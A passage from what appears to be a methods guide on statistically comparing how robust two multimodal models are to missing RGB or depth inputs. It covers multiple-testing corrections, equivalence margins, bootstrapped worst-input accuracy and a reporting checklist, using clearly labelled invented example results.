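They also differ on what to conclude when there is no significant gain. Du's default is to claim no improvement. Knopov and Shvai hold that the experiment should have been large enough to support a conclusion either way, and that otherwise a failure to find a difference shows little. Du's rule protects against false claims of progress, but a lab that follows it with three seeds will never find an improvement, however large, and will still not know whether its methods are equivalent. For a robustness comparison, the t interval on paired differences with at least six seeds, shown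 next to the margin, gives more information for about the same effort.

### Testing several input conditions

A robustness paper usually compares methods in more than one input condition. These are invented accuracies for the same ten trained models in the other two conditions.

| Seed | Both inputs: A | Both inputs: B | Depth only: A | Depth only: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 57.9 | 57.4 |
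| 2 | 65.0 | 65.7 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| 3 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 58.1 | 57.9 |
| 4 | 65.2 | 65.9 | 57.0 | 57.8 |
| 5 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 58.8 | 58.1 |

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%, and with the seven conditions of a three-sensor model it is 30%. The tests in one comparison are not independent, because the same trained models appear in all of them, so the true figure is usually lower, though still above 5%.

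Bonferroni's correction for multiple tests multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's correction limits false alarms just as well and is never less powerful. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. It raises the paired t-test p-values from 0.006 to 0.019 with both inputs and from 0.076 to 0.15 with RGB only, and leaves the depth-only value at 0.72. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences that a paper reports as real, and Krishnamachari recommends it for long lists of tests.

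Researchers have to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models with random rewards, sorts 290 tests into seven families of 10 to 150 and applies Holm's correction within each. Researchers can instead name one primary comparison in advance, such as accuracy with depth missing, and correct only the others. A paper needs the correction to claim that method A is better than method B in at least one condition, but not to claim that A is better in every condition or that the two are equivalent in every condition, since every test must then succeed.

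A small p-value is also not enough if the gap is too small to matter. Before the main experiment, Reveron-Fonseca set a threshold of 15 points for the advantage of an agent with memory over a memoryless agent of the same size that could see the time. The measured advantage was 3.3 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.0 and a corrected p-value of 0.041. Reveron-Fonseca reported the hypothesis as not supported, although the advantage was probably real.

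In the room example, B is 0.5 points better than A with both inputs (95% interval 0.24 to 0.76). Someone who cares mainly about a broken depth sensor might still prefer A if that loss is small enough. They can test whether A is worse by less than a chosen margin, which researchers call non-inferiority. A passes with a one-point margin because the whole interval for A minus B (−0.76 to −0.24) lies above −1.

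An average over conditions can hide differences between two methods. In the comparison that Knopov and Shvai started from, the methods' averages over five test sets differed by only 0.006, but one method was ahead by 0.028 on one set and behind by 0.012 on another. Both of these gaps exceed the equivalence margin of 0.01, while the difference in averages does not.

### When the weakest condition changes between seeds

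Worst-input accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the conditions tested, needs more care than an average because the worst condition can change from seed to seed. In the example, on seeds 1, 3 and 5, A is least accurate when given only RGB, and on seeds 2 and 4, when given only depth. On every seed except 2, B is least accurate when given only RGB.

If the tester takes the lower score in each run, each run has one number per method, and the paired interval can be calculated as before. The means are 57.18 for A and 56.96 for B, a difference of 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.70 to 1.14.

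The alternative is to average each condition over the runs first and take the lower average. That gives 57.8 for A (depth only) and 57.2 for B (RGB only), a difference of 0.6. There is no simple formula for the uncertainty of this difference, because another set of runs could make a different condition the weakest. A bootstrap can take this into account:

1. Draw five seeds from the five, with replacement. For each seed drawn, keep all the scores of both methods in every condition.
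2. Average each method's scores in each condition.
3. Take the lower average for each method, and subtract B's from A's.
4. Repeat this many times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Suppose the draw is seeds 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5. A averages 57.6 with RGB only and 57.9 with depth only, so its weakest condition is now RGB only. B averages 56.7 and 57.7, so A's lower average exceeds B's by 0.9. Over all 3,125 possible draws, A's weakest condition is RGB only in 40% of cases, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.28 to 1.04.

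Resampling the conditions separately would give a wrong interval because it breaks the link between scores from the same trained model. Fixing depth-only as A's weakest condition and resampling only those scores would also be wrong, because it ignores the uncertainty about which condition is weakest. Even when computed correctly, the interval is probably too narrow with five seeds, for the reason Knopov and Shvai give, so −0.28 to 1.04 is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

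With a one-point margin, the two definitions lead to different conclusions. The 90% interval for the lower score in each run is −0.49 to 0.93, which is within the margin, so the methods count as equivalent. The bootstrap for the lower average can't establish equivalence, because a 90% interval from five seeds would be too narrow to trust.

### When datasets disagree

Rankings often change from one dataset to another, as Cui and colleagues found for fusion methods. Some reversals are real and others are noise. A tester can tell them apart by comparing the gap between two methods on one dataset with the gap on another, instead of counting how many datasets each method wins.

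Suppose the example above comes from SUN RGB-D, where A leads by 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.34, and that A trails by 0.3 points on NYU Depth V2 with a standard error of 0.5. The two differences are 1.1 points apart, and the standard error of that gap is $\sqrt{0.34^2+0.5^2} = 0.6$. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.3 to 2.5, so there is no good evidence that the ranking reverses between the datasets. More runs on NYU Depth V2 would be more useful than trying to explain why A does worse there.

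Other reversals are too large to be explained by chance. The share of backward passes skipped by Shoeb and colleagues' method was 4.6 points higher than an earlier method's when the learning rate fell during training, but 20.1 points lower when the rate stayed constant. Both intervals over three seeds were less than 1.5 points wide. An average over the two schedules would not describe the result under either one. Krishnamachari advises researchers to report such settings separately and to show where the method does not help.

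For a claim that A is better on room images in general, the sample size is the number of independent datasets, not the number of runs. A hundred seeds on SUN RGB-D still count as one dataset. By the sign-flip argument, A would have to do better on at least six independent datasets before an exact test could reach p < 0.05. SUN RGB-D and NYU Depth V2 don't count as two, because SUN RGB-D contains NYU Depth V2. A paper that uses only these datasets can support a claim about each of them but not about room images in general.

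### The results table and what else to look for

The complete results for A and B follow. The intervals come from paired differences over five seeds, and Holm's correction covers the three input conditions. A and B are considered equivalent if the 90% interval lies within the one-point margin. The last two rows summarise the conditions in which an input is missing.

| Input condition | A: mean (standard deviation) | B: mean (standard deviation) | A − B | 95% interval | 90% interval | Seeds with A ahead | Corrected p | Verdict |
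|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64.50 (0.66) | 65.00 (0.87) | −0.50 | −0.76 to −0.24 | −0.70 to −0.30 | 0 of 5 | 0.019 | B better, by less than the margin |
| RGB only | 58.00 (1.32) | 57.20 (1.00) | 0.80 | −0.13 to 1.73 | 0.08 to 1.52 | 4 of 5 | 0.15 | Undecided |
| Depth only | 57.80 (0.72) | 57.70 (0.34) | 0.10 | −0.63 to 0.83 | −0.46 to 0.66 | 3 of 5 | 0.72 | Equivalent |
| Mean of RGB only and depth only | 57.90 (0.58) | 57.45 (0.51) | 0.45 | −0.01 to 0.91 | 0.10 to 0.80 | 4 of 5 | | Equivalent |
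| Lower of the two in each run | 57.18 (0.79) | 56.96 (0.72) | 0.22 | −0.70 to 1.14 | −0.49 to 0.93 | 2 of 5 | | Equivalent |

These results don't support the claim that A is more robust than B. With about eight more paired seeds, the tester would have a good chance of detecting a one-point gain on RGB-only inputs, even if the spread is larger than the first five runs suggest.

A reader of any paper that compares robustness to missing inputs should be able to find the following:

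- which inputs the researchers removed, what they put in their place, and whether the training data were complete
- scores for a model trained on each input alone, and for an ordinary multimodal model with modality dropout
- the number of tuning trials for each method, and the validation score that selected the winner
- the number of runs, and what changed between them (seeds, splits, masks or sweeps)
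- how many runs failed, and the rule for excluding them, which the researchers should have fixed before they saw any results
- the score of every run in every input condition, at least in an appendix
- the difference between the methods with a labelled interval, and whether the runs were paired
- the primary comparison and the margin, both fixed in advance, and any correction for the other tests
- the definition of worst-input accuracy, and the condition that produced it
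- the conditions and datasets in which the proposed method does not win
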